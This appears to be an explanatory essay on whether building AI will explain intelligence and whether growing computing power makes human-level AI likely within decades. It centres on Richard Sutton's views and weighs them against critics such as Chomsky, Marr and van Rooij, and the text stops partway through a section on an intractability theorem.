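# Will building AI explain intelligence, and does growing computing power put human-level AI within decades?

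## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines, chiefly computer programs, that act intelligently. The American computer scientist John McCarthy coined the name in a proposal for a 1956 workshop. The proposal rested on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. This conjecture does not settle whether building such machines will explain intelligence, or when they will match human intelligence.

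Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and co-author of a textbook on learning machines, has answered both questions. His first claim is that understanding intelligence is perhaps the greatest goal in science, and that people will achieve it by building AI. In the abstract of his lecture *The Future of AI*, Sutton (2016) called understanding intelligence the most important discovery of our age, "perhaps of any age". In his slides for another talk, *Creating Human-level AI*, he placed it alongside the discovery of DNA's structure, Darwin's theory of evolution and the splitting of the atom.

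The second claim is that computing keeps getting cheaper and that this puts human-level AI within decades. The same slides give a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance that it never comes. Sutton puts these guesses next to a chart of computing power per $1,000, which he labels "the computational megatrend".

Either claim could be true and the other false. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, observed that chess programs reached grandmaster level by using large amounts of computation in place of understanding. If the same substitution worked for everything else people do, human-level AI could arrive soon and explain very little. The reverse is also possible. McCarthy thought that the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He wrote that most researchers believed the field needed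 new fundamental ideas, and so nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. On that view, a theory of intelligence might come next year or next century, regardless of the price of chips.

Sutton's wording makes the claims harder to separate. His slides describe the creation of human-level AI as the moment when people understand the principles of intelligence well enough to design beings as intelligent as themselves. By that definition, a machine as intelligent as people would not count if its makers did not understand its intelligence, so any date for human-level AI would also be a date for understanding intelligence. Testing the claims separately requires a definition of human-level AI based only on what the machine can do.

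### Intelligence

Sutton takes his definition from McCarthy, who called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes strength, money and luck. By this definition, two robots that run the same program on different motors are equally intelligent, even though they may differ in what they can achieve. The definition doesn't mention people or brains, so animals and machines can also be more or less intelligent. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, Sutton insisted that the ability comes in degrees and that cats are "really intelligent". McCarthy admitted that nobody could yet define intelligence without relating it to human intelligence, because nobody could say in general which computational procedures to call intelligent.

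In the abstract of a talk at Stanford, Sutton (2023) proposed that a goal is well described as maximizing a number, the reward, that the agent receives from outside. This idea comes from his own field, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The program acts, receives its reward, and adjusts both its choice of actions and its estimate of how much reward each situation will lead to later.

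Most of the AI that the public knows starts with a large language model, a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. The network is a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers. Developers then usually train it further on sample answers and on people's ratings, so that it answers questions and carries out tasks. This further training often uses reinforcement learning, so the two approaches overlap, but Sutton sees a deep difference between them. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he considers reinforcement learning "basic AI", and in his Stanford abstract he denies that intelligence is the ability to mimic people.

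The main rival definition comes from Chollet (2019). *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalize from that experience. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play an unfamiliar game equally well, but one needs a hundred rounds and the other ten million. Both are equally able to achieve the goal of winning, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure. He regards skill alone as weak evidence of intelligence, because unlimited practice or built-in knowledge can produce it in a system that barely generalizes.

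The choice of definition especially affects the second claim. Cheap computing lets AI systems practice more, which improves their skill, but it is less clear that it helps them learn more efficiently.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points to a collection of some seventy definitions of intelligence and doubts that anyone will merge them into one. He treats intelligence as a bundle of properties, including reasoning, adaptability and efficiency, and thinks this explains some of the stranger disagreements in the field. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that language models understand language as people do, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has said that AI systems are not as smart as a house cat.

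### Human-level AI

Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do. Many writers now use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean much the same thing. People dispute the threshold because "human level" does not specify which humans, which work, or what a machine must do to show that it has reached that level.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND, lists eight definitions of artificial general intelligence in use. OpenAI's founding charter refers to "most economically valuable work". One survey definition requires a machine to do most human professions at the level of a typical human, while a stricter one requires it to do virtually all cognitive tasks at the level of the best professionals. Others are based on the machine's effects,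 such as the automation of AI research itself or an economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A machine could meet some of these definitions years before it meets others.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to replace the argument with a measurement that compares AI with a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human cognition, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and weighted them equally. To measure these abilities, they adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The test leaves out physical skill and specialized professional know-how, so an employer could not tell from even a score of 100% which jobs the machine could take over.

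A date for human-level AI means little without the exact question that forecasters answered. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024), some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Both groups were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap. They suggest that it may have arisen partly because the second group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, or because some respondents took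 adoption into account despite the instructions.

Some critics want to drop the comparison with humans. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ too much in schooling, culture and tools to serve as a fixed reference point, and that even a representative person is good only at the narrow range of things that human life demands. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also denies that human cognition is meaningfully general. These are good objections to a precise threshold for human-level AI but weaker ones to a rough threshold, because a machine that could do the work of nearly every accountant and nearly every physicist would be momentous whether or not its intelligence was "general" in a mathematician's sense.

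Without an agreed threshold, people have reached opposite conclusions about the same systems. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature*, answered yes. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high test scores with real-world flexibility. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said that for him personally "we're there". Neither man named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

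The term "AGI" is confusing partly because it conflates how broad a system's abilities are with how strong they are. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google made this point to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He argues that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In his view, AGI arrived with those models years ago.

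### Moore's law and the arithmetic of doubling

People use the name "Moore's law" for at least three different trends.

Moore's law originally described the number of components on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, looked at how many components a chip held when the cost per component was lowest, and found that the number had roughly doubled every year. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed* reproduces the passage in which he projected 65,000 components per chip by 1975. Moore (1975) expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, because part of the growth had come from cleverer circuit design and he thought those gains would run out. This version became standard, and it is usually stated for transistors, the tiny switches that make up most of a modern chip.

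Price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar buys. It depends on the number of transistors but also on how fast they switch, how well the design uses them and what the chip costs. The chart in Sutton's slides is titled "Moore's law" but shows price-performance, with computer power per $1,000 doubling every 18 months.

Training compute is the total number of operations that developers use to train a model. For the largest models, it has grown much faster than either of the other two. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that it grows by a factor of four to five each year. Better chips account for only part of this growth, because a company can also buy more chips and run them longer. If it spends ten times as much at constant prices, it gets ten times the compute.

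Researchers measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A total in FLOP differs from a speed in FLOP per second, as a distance in miles differs from a speed in miles per hour. A computer that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for a million seconds, or about twelve days, performs 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in total. Because the numbers are so large, researchers compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

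A doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. Ten doublings multiply it by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, which is about three orders of magnitude. Moore's first projection was that ten yearly doublings would take a chip from 64 components to about 65,000. Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth over a decade, as the three trends show if each holds steady for ten years.

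| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors on a chip (Moore's 1975 rate) | 2 years | 32 times |
| Computing power per $1,000 (Sutton's slides) | 18 months | about 100 times |
| Training compute of the largest models (at four times a year) | 6 months | about 1 million times |

An argument that uses "Moore's law" to predict a date can therefore go wrong by a factor of thousands if it switches from one trend to another.

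### Three kinds of understanding

The first claim depends on what "understand" means. Understanding a thing can mean being able to build it, being able to predict what it will do, or having a theory of why it works.

People can build AI without the other two. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, contrasts AI with rocketry, where engineers could already use physics to predict where a rocket would go. Modern AI has advanced mostly by large-scale trial and error. Researchers keep whatever raises performance on standard tests, an approach some of them call alchemy.

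Researchers can predict at least one result of training, a model's final loss, which measures its prediction errors. They use "scaling laws", regularities that link this loss to the resources used in training. The simplest form is *L* = *aC*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to past results. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by the same percentage, which would be about 11% if *b* were 0.05. The pattern has held over many orders of magnitude, so a laboratory can estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying to train it. But the laws don't explain why the curve has that shape, and existing theory often cannot predict when a network will be unreliable.

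A theory would supply the reasons and let people work out what would happen if some part of the system were different. The makers of a neural network can inspect every number and equation in it. But Nguyen writes that when a network does something surprising, it is often unclear whether to look for the cause in single units, the interaction of layers, the training process or the data.

Theory can also run ahead of prediction. Biologists can explain heredity and natural selection while living things remain hard to predict or control.

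Most of the achievements that Sutton compares with AI, such as understanding DNA and evolution, are explanations, so his first claim needs a theory as well as a working machine. His Stanford abstract quotes the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand". Read strictly, this makes creation necessary for understanding but not sufficient. McCarthy applied a harsher test, writing that whenever a program needs a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, its designers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the job efficiently. By that standard, a machine that reached human level through sheer computation would confirm Sutton's second claim but leave the first unproved.

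## The case that building AI will explain intelligence

Sutton argued for his first claim in his talk *Creating Human-level AI*. He gave the talk on 3 January 2015 to an audience that included AI researchers, economists and lawyers, according to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

Sutton's argument starts from the idea that people are biological machines. If they are, he reasons, they will eventually reverse engineer themselves, learn how they work, and then surely be able to make improvements. Engineers have materials that evolution never had, and they can try changes much faster. They can also escape local minima, designs that every small change makes worse even though a very different design would be better. Evolution tends to get stuck in these because it works mostly by small changes.

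As it stands, this argument puts understanding intelligence before building it. It gives a good reason to think that human-level AI is possible, since engineers can presumably recreate what nature has made. But it gives no reason to think that AI researchers will do the reverse engineering. Neuroscientists might do it, and AI might come afterwards.

Sutton's argument needs a further step, which he explained most clearly ten years later in his interview with Patel. He divides history into an age of replicators and an age of design. Plants, animals and people make copies of themselves without knowing how the copies work, so parents can produce an intelligent being without understanding its intelligence. Designers understand what they make and can therefore change it. On this view, building a mind brings understanding because building is a kind of design. The step fails if builders can get an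 intelligent machine roughly as parents get a child, by starting a process they don't understand and waiting for the result.

The idea that people can learn about minds by building them is much older than Sutton. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s, defended it in their lecture for the 1975 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The published version, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), describes each new machine as an experiment, which the builder carries out by running the machine and studying what it does. Newell and Simon wanted to test whether a system that stores and manipulates symbols has everything that general intelligence requires.

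Sutton likes to quote Feynman's remark "What I cannot create, I do not understand," but it gives weaker support. It was on Feynman's blackboard when he died in 1988, near the note "Know how to solve every problem that has been solved." He probably meant working out results for oneself. Doing so shows why the results are true, which building by trial and error may not do.

### The bitter lesson

In the abstract of his 2016 lecture, Sutton called the prize "almost within reach". He linked it to what he considers the longest trend in AI, towards cheaper computation and a greater role for search and learning. In this version of the argument, cheap computing helps researchers understand intelligence as well as build intelligent machines.

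Sutton (2019) based his best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, on the same trend. He looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge of a task. In chess, most researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching ahead on a massive scale. Computer Go followed the same course twenty years later, except that the programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Researchers in computer vision first wrote programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes, and later abandoned them for neural networks that learn what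 to look for.

Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake of building in what they know because it always helps at first and is satisfying. Later the program stops improving, and its complications make it harder to use methods that can take advantage of more computation.

In his 2015 slides, Sutton described the same choice as one between "design" and "meta-design". Designers use their intuitions about human intelligence to build a machine that works similarly. Meta-designers supply only general principles and algorithms, and let computation and data determine the rest. He reads the history of AI as a long-run victory for meta-design.

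This is in tension with his first claim. He expects people to understand artificial minds because people will have designed them, yet he advises builders to leave most of the design to a learning process, so people would design only part of the resulting mind.

Sutton deals with the problem by narrowing what there is to understand. In the essay he writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. He argues that these belong to the outside world, which is endlessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods by which a mind can find and capture that complexity. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026) reports that in a talk in Shanghai in July 2026 he called even three-dimensional space and the laws of physics mere contents of this particular world.

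Sutton also has a scientific reason for leaving human knowledge out. He writes that building in people's discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works. If a program starts with a lot of expert knowledge and performs well, its makers can't easily tell how much its learning contributed.

So Sutton's goal is a theory of how minds learn. Around 2017, in the University of Alberta's *Unexpected insights from an AI rock star*, he had already predicted that people will understand themselves only "in outline, not in the specifics". He said the important parts are the abilities to achieve goals and to understand the world.

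### What the theory might look like

In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) described how they would look for such a theory over the following five to ten years. Their stated aim is a basic understanding of computational intelligence rather than immediate applications. They want an agent that starts out as simple and general as possible and becomes complex only by spending a long time in a complex world.

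Their basic agent has four parts. Perception turns the agent's past experience into a summary of its present situation. A policy chooses an action for that situation. A value function estimates how much reward will follow. A transition model predicts what situation and reward an action will lead to, so the agent can simulate actions before taking them. The design comes from a model that Sutton proposed as common to AI, psychology, control theory, neuroscience and economics. If he is right, the same outline fits a squirrel, a chess program and a central bank, and this breadth would make it a theory of intelligence in general.

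The value function is among the best understood of these parts. Agents can learn it by temporal-difference learning, which Sutton helped to develop and describes as learning "a guess from a guess". Suppose a chess player puts her chance of winning at 50%, then at 65% after taking a bishop. The 15-point rise reinforces the move straight away, so she can learn from it before the game ends. Neuroscientists later used the method to explain reward signals in animal brains, so it is probably Sutton's best example of work on machines that led to a theory of natural minds.

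Much of the rest is unsolved, and the plan approaches it from the simplest cases. The first of its twelve steps concerns a learner that predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. After each prediction, the learner corrects every weight by the rule

*w<sub>i</sub>* ← *w<sub>i</sub>* + *α<sub>i</sub>* (*t* − *y*) *x<sub>i</sub>*

where *y* is the prediction, *t* is the right answer, *x<sub>i</sub>* is the input and *w<sub>i</sub>* is its weight. The step size *α<sub>i</sub>* determines how far the weight moves in response to an error. Often an expert picks one step size for the whole system. Sutton and colleagues want the system to learn a separate one for each weight, so that it learns quickly about relevant inputs and slowly about irrelevant ones. They point out that researchers have not definitively answered some basic questions even in this setting,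 such as what happens when the learner continually rescales its inputs.

This is a modest start on what may be the greatest prize in science. Sutton, who is chief scientific adviser at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), called the plan a retreat, according to Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022). But scientists normally isolate a difficulty in the simplest setting where it arises, and doing so is much more likely to produce explanations than making a large system larger.

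The plan's eleventh step has since grown into an architecture called OaK, for "options and knowledge". The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that Sutton illustrated it at MIT with a video of a baby playing with toys. The baby notices that a toy makes a sound, which gives it a feature of the world to care about. Without being told to, it sets itself the problem of making the sound again. Solving the problem gives it a skill, or "option", and it then learns what using the skill leads to. It can use that knowledge to plan, and it can notice further features, building more abstract ideas on simpler ones. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of an earlier talk on the design, every part of the system learns continually.

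Nobody has yet shown that this works at scale. Sutton told his MIT audience that he had no large examples because OaK needs reliable continual learning, which the field lacks. An ordinary network trained on something new often loses much of what it learned before, and it can gradually lose its ability to learn at all. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called the forgetting "totally curable". He proposes combining the separate step sizes with an algorithm that keeps adding new, randomly set units to the network. This problem belongs to the second of the plan's twelve steps, although he and his colleagues never intended to take the steps strictly in order.

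In July 2026 Sutton left the startup Keen Technologies and founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, his former student, to build such agents. In his announcement, quoted in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), Sutton describes the company as "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence". Its engineering target is an agent with a trillion adjustable numbers that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. The target matters for the first claim too, because an agent that uses so little power would do much better than today's systems on McCarthy's test of whether designers understand what they build.

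### Would a theory of learning be enough?

Sutton told the MIT audience that the core of a generally intelligent agent might fit into about five pages of code. If somebody wrote that code, would they have explained intelligence?

The comparison with Darwin suggests that building AI could explain intelligence. Natural selection is a simple process that can be described without mentioning eyes or feathers, yet it explains how both came about. The structure of DNA likewise showed how living things could store and copy hereditary information, without revealing what most genes do. Someone who knew how any mind forms its ideas would know something equally deep, even if they couldn't list the ideas in a single mind. Sutton can reasonably leave out the contents of minds, because biologists leave out just as much when they explain life by evolution.

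But Darwin gave reasons as well as a recipe. Anyone who grants that creatures vary, that they pass on their variations and that some variations help them leave more offspring can see why species become adapted to their surroundings. Five pages of code might come without such reasons. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, is already a short recipe of this kind. It adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's errors. Sutton told Patel that nothing in this method makes a network generalize well to new situations, and that when one does, it is because researchers fiddled with it until it did. To explain more than gradient descent does, a replacement would need to come with an account of why it generalizes, in what kinds of world it would fail and what each part contributes.

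The method of learning is also hard to separate from the contents. In the essay, Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks keep a few built-in notions, such as convolution, which makes a network look for the same pattern in every part of an image. This works because a cat in the left corner looks much like a cat in the right, which is a fact about the visible world. Evolution may have built many more such facts into human brains. If so, a theory of learning from experience could be correct for intelligence in general and still leave out much of why people think as they do.

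How much this matters depends on whose intelligence the theory is about. Sutton wants a single "science of mind, whether artificial or natural", a phrase he reaffirmed in Edify's *The Power of Positive Reinforcement*. He complained to Schachtel (2025) that psychologists show no interest in this new field and only want to do a natural science. On the Sequoia podcast, though, he treated animal learning as a source of inspiration that doesn't constrain AI. That is sensible advice for an engineer, but it is too permissive for a science of all minds, which also has to explain facts about animals.

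Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, give building AI a more limited role. They see AI systems as a source of candidate quantitative theories of mental processes, which researchers can then test against data on people and animals. They also agree with Sutton that current models cannot learn as humans do.

This also seems the right way to understand Sutton's claim. He promised only an outline, so a theory of how minds learn would be enough for the prize. But the theory would have to explain why its methods work, and researchers would have to find the same principles in animals. A successful machine would not by itself meet either condition.

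### Supporters who point to language models

Others think that AI has already begun to explain intelligence, and their evidence is the technology that Sutton regards as a dead end.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google researcher who believes that AGI arrived with the first large language models, argues in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that intelligence is fundamentally prediction. Some neuroscientists have long believed that the brain evolved to predict what happens next. Agüera y Arcas extends the idea to all life, and he takes language models as strong support for it. Networks trained only to predict text could also translate, summarize and answer questions. This makes sense, because people write about almost everything they think about, so a network that predicts text well needs some grasp of many subjects, such as arithmetic and why people quarrel.

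Doris Tsao, a Berkeley neuroscientist known for working out how monkeys' brains represent faces, says that advances in machine learning have taught people more about the essence of intelligence than neuroscience has in the past hundred years. She told this to James Somers for his article *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking* in *The New Yorker* (November 2025).

Sutton concedes part of this. On the Sequoia podcast he called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough, and said that language had always been the holdout for symbolic methods. Language models are a good example of how building AI can settle a question about intelligence in general. Researchers could argue for decades about whether a machine needs explicit rules of grammar to use language fluently, and building these models showed that it doesn't. Only evidence about people can show whether they also do without such rules.

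But he added that fluent language is only "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He gave no way of measuring this. The figure is also hard to reconcile with his remark to Patel a year earlier that language is "just a small veneer". In that interview he said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

Sutton and Agüera y Arcas are closer than they appear, because both put prediction at the center of their theories. The value function and the transition model in Sutton's agent both make predictions. The two men disagree about what a mind has to predict. Sutton's agent predicts the consequences of its own actions and then observes whether it was right. He told Patel that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, and that people are the ones who have a model of the world. In June 2026 he argued that generative AI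 cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

This contrast was sharper when developers trained language models only on text. They now also train many models by reinforcement learning, using feedback on whether a proof is valid or a program runs. Sutton accepts that a system can have a real goal in mathematics, but he regards this as a special case because the rules are known in advance, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world works. His objection therefore has very little force against AI that assists mathematicians, though it still has some against household robots.

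His other objection, which is about method, counts more heavily against Tsao. He told Patel that language models are "not a good way to do science", because their training data are so vast that nobody really knows what they contain. When a model solves a problem, researchers have to guess whether it generalized or had been trained on something similar. They can reduce this difficulty by training smaller models on text they have chosen, but it remains serious for the largest models and makes it hard to say what their success shows about the essence of intelligence.

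### Is it the greatest prize?

Sutton has varied the strength of this claim. He called AI "a great scientific prize" in 2015, "maybe the greatest scientific prize of all time" around 2017, and a "grand" prize by 2022. In Amii's *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025), he called understanding intelligence "one of the few great goods in the universe". The same profile describes building AI as, for him, just one path to understanding minds, which is a weaker claim than that building AI will explain intelligence.

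Sutton's comparisons are of different kinds. Darwin's theory is great mainly because of what it explains, while the splitting of the atom is famous mainly for what followed, including the atomic power and atomic bombs that Sutton's slide mentions. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann also split uranium in 1938 without understanding what they had done. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch could explain it within weeks because physicists already had a workable theory of the nucleus. AI researchers who build something surprising have no comparable theory of intelligence to turn to.

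In 2022 Sutton changed the comparison. In Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022), he defined the prize as understanding intelligence well enough to create, or become, beings of greater intelligence, and compared it with the rise of human life on Earth. In his talk on the Alberta Plan that summer, he compared it with the rise of life itself. Both were events rather than discoveries, and they matter because of what followed.

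He expects changes in work and play, in people's sense of self and in their attitudes to life and death. These are large changes, but most would follow from the existence of very intelligent machines, whether or not anyone understood them. They therefore show why AI is important, and do little to show that understanding intelligence is a greater achievement than understanding evolution.

The claim is still strong when judged only by what we would learn. People use intelligence to make every other discovery, and a theory that covered animals, people and machines would change psychology, economics and philosophy together. That would make it comparable in importance to Darwin's theory. To rank it first, Sutton would have to compare it with quantum mechanics or an explanation of how life began, but his case rests on a few favourable examples. He also defines intelligence as only the ability to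 achieve goals, so a complete theory of it could leave open why people have conscious experiences, which many philosophers consider the hardest question about the mind.

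## The case that machines can be built without explaining minds

Many cognitive scientists think engineers can get a machine to do what people do without finding out how people do it, and often without finding out how the machine does it. They disagree with Sutton, who expects people to understand the minds they build because he sees building as a kind of design.

### Marr's levels

This view rests on a distinction the neuroscientist David Marr drew in *Vision* (1982). He argued that understanding a system that processes information requires answering questions at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out.

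Marr's example was a cash register. It adds prices, and addition is the right operation partly because a bill should come to the same total whatever order the items are rung up in. The register might add in decimal or in binary, using cogs or transistors. Someone could know how every part works and still not know why the machine adds prices instead of multiplying them.

An answer at one level leaves the others largely open. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the task of sorting a list. One method is to keep swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Another is to take the items one at a time and insert each where it belongs. A computer could carry out either method, and so could a brain, a set of water pipes or a group of people. An observer who sees only jumbled lists going in and sorted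 lists coming out cannot tell which method is being used or what is carrying it out.

The makers of a large language model know its hardware, and they chose the task of predicting text. But the training process, rather than a designer, produced the method the network uses to answer questions. The makers can therefore build a working machine while knowing little about its algorithmic level. Even if they worked out the network's method, they would still have to show that people use the same one.

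### Chomsky and Norvig

The linguist Noam Chomsky has long complained that AI researchers mistake prediction for explanation. In a 2012 interview with *The Atlantic*, he imagined replacing the physics department with endless videos of what happens outside the window. A computer that analysed the videos might predict the next events better than any physicist could. But it would contribute nothing to physics, he argued, because physicists want principles, and they look for them in artificial experiments that exclude most of what happens outside. At an MIT symposium the year before, Chomsky had said that defining success as "approximating unanalyzed data" was new in the history of science.

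Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, answered Chomsky's symposium remarks in an essay, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011). Statistical models already dominated web search, speech recognition and machine translation. Norvig conceded that engineering success doesn't prove a theory right, but he counted it as evidence for the theory. He also thought accurate description is a larger part of science than Chomsky allowed. He saw language as a product of history and habit, full of tendencies rather than laws, so a statistical model might be the correct kind of theory for it.

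Norvig's best example came from Chomsky himself. In 1957 Chomsky observed that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, while the same words in reverse order are not. Presumably neither sequence had ever occurred in English, so he concluded that any statistical model would treat both as equally remote from English. Norvig cited the computer scientist Fernando Pereira, who trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text and found that it made the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times more probable than its reverse. The model grouped words into rough classes, so it could assign probabilities to sequences that were not in its training text.

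Pereira's result refutes a claim about what statistics can capture, but it doesn't answer the complaint about explanation. His model doesn't explain why English has the word order it has, or why children learn it so easily. Norvig accepted that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by inspecting them one at a time. He thought people could still gain insight by studying which cases the model handles well and which it gets wrong. That is a reasonable research programme, but on this account the understanding comes from work people do after they have built the machine.

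Chomsky returned to the subject in a 2023 *New York Times* essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, written with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull. They argued that an explanation covers what could not happen as well as what does. They wrote that language models learn possible human languages and impossible ones equally easily. If so, we could learn nothing from a model's success with English about why human languages take the forms they do. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim about impossible languages by training small models on English and on artificially distorted versions of it, some with the words shuffled or reversed. The models learned ordinary English more readily. Researchers therefore learned something about Chomsky's question by building models, although they still lack a theory of why the two kinds of language differ.

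### Makeism and decoys

Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, cognitive scientists at Radboud University, have made the most sustained attack on the idea that building cognition is enough to explain it. They and their colleagues call this idea "makeism". Some makeists also believe that nobody can explain cognition without building it, and Sutton uses Feynman's remark about creating and understanding to make this point. All makeists assume that engineers can build cognition.

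Van Rooij and colleagues find this assumption at the start of the field. In 1957 Herbert Simon announced that there were "now in the world machines that think", and predicted that the range of problems they could handle would come to match the range of the human mind. Twenty years later Wendy Lehnert, who worked on question-answering programs, explained the appeal of writing programs to study how people think. A psychologist can hardly design an experiment to find out how people answer "What's your name?", but a programmer can write down a theory of how they do it, run it and see where it fails. Van Rooij and colleagues agree that such failures are informative, but they object to treating a program that succeeds as an explanation.

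They also deny that anyone will build a machine with human-level cognition in the next few decades. They argue any system that appears to have it will be a "decoy" that resembles a mind closely enough to mislead people who study minds. They think this already happens when psychologists use language models as models of human thought or as substitutes for human participants in experiments.

Van Rooij and colleagues propose instead to use the concepts of computing without trying to build a mind. A theorist defines exactly what a mental capacity consists of, at Marr's computational level, and then works out mathematically whether any brain could do it in a realistic time. Suppose a theorist proposes that people plan their day by comparing every possible combination of 50 optional activities. There are 2<sup>50</sup> combinations, or more than a quadrillion, so no brain works like that and the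 theorist has to revise the theory. This method is slow, and they think science cannot go any faster, but it can rule out theories of the mind without anyone building a machine.

### The theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues support their prediction with a mathematical proof about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to produce a human-like AI by learning from examples of human behaviour. They make her job far easier than a real engineer's. Her data contain no errors, she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and she can draw as many examples as she has time for.

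Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b*, and comes from a probability distribution *D*, which describes how often each pair occurs. A situation is a string of *n* ones and zeros, so *n* measures how complicated situations can get. Out of the set *B* of all possible behaviours, only the subset *B<sub>s</sub>* would be human-like in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

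Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the score that random guessing would get. If a quarter of all behaviours would pass as human, guessing scores 25%, and the program has to beat that by only the small margin *ε*(*n*). This margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* for some fixed number *d*. Ingenia also needs only a small probability of success, which may shrink under the same condition.

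Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. For *n* = 100, that is a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps per second finishes in a thousandth of a second. If the number of steps grows as 2<sup>*n*</sup>, the same computer needs about 40 trillion years, and each additional bit doubles the time. They show that Ingenia's problem is "NP-hard", meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves all such problems quickly.

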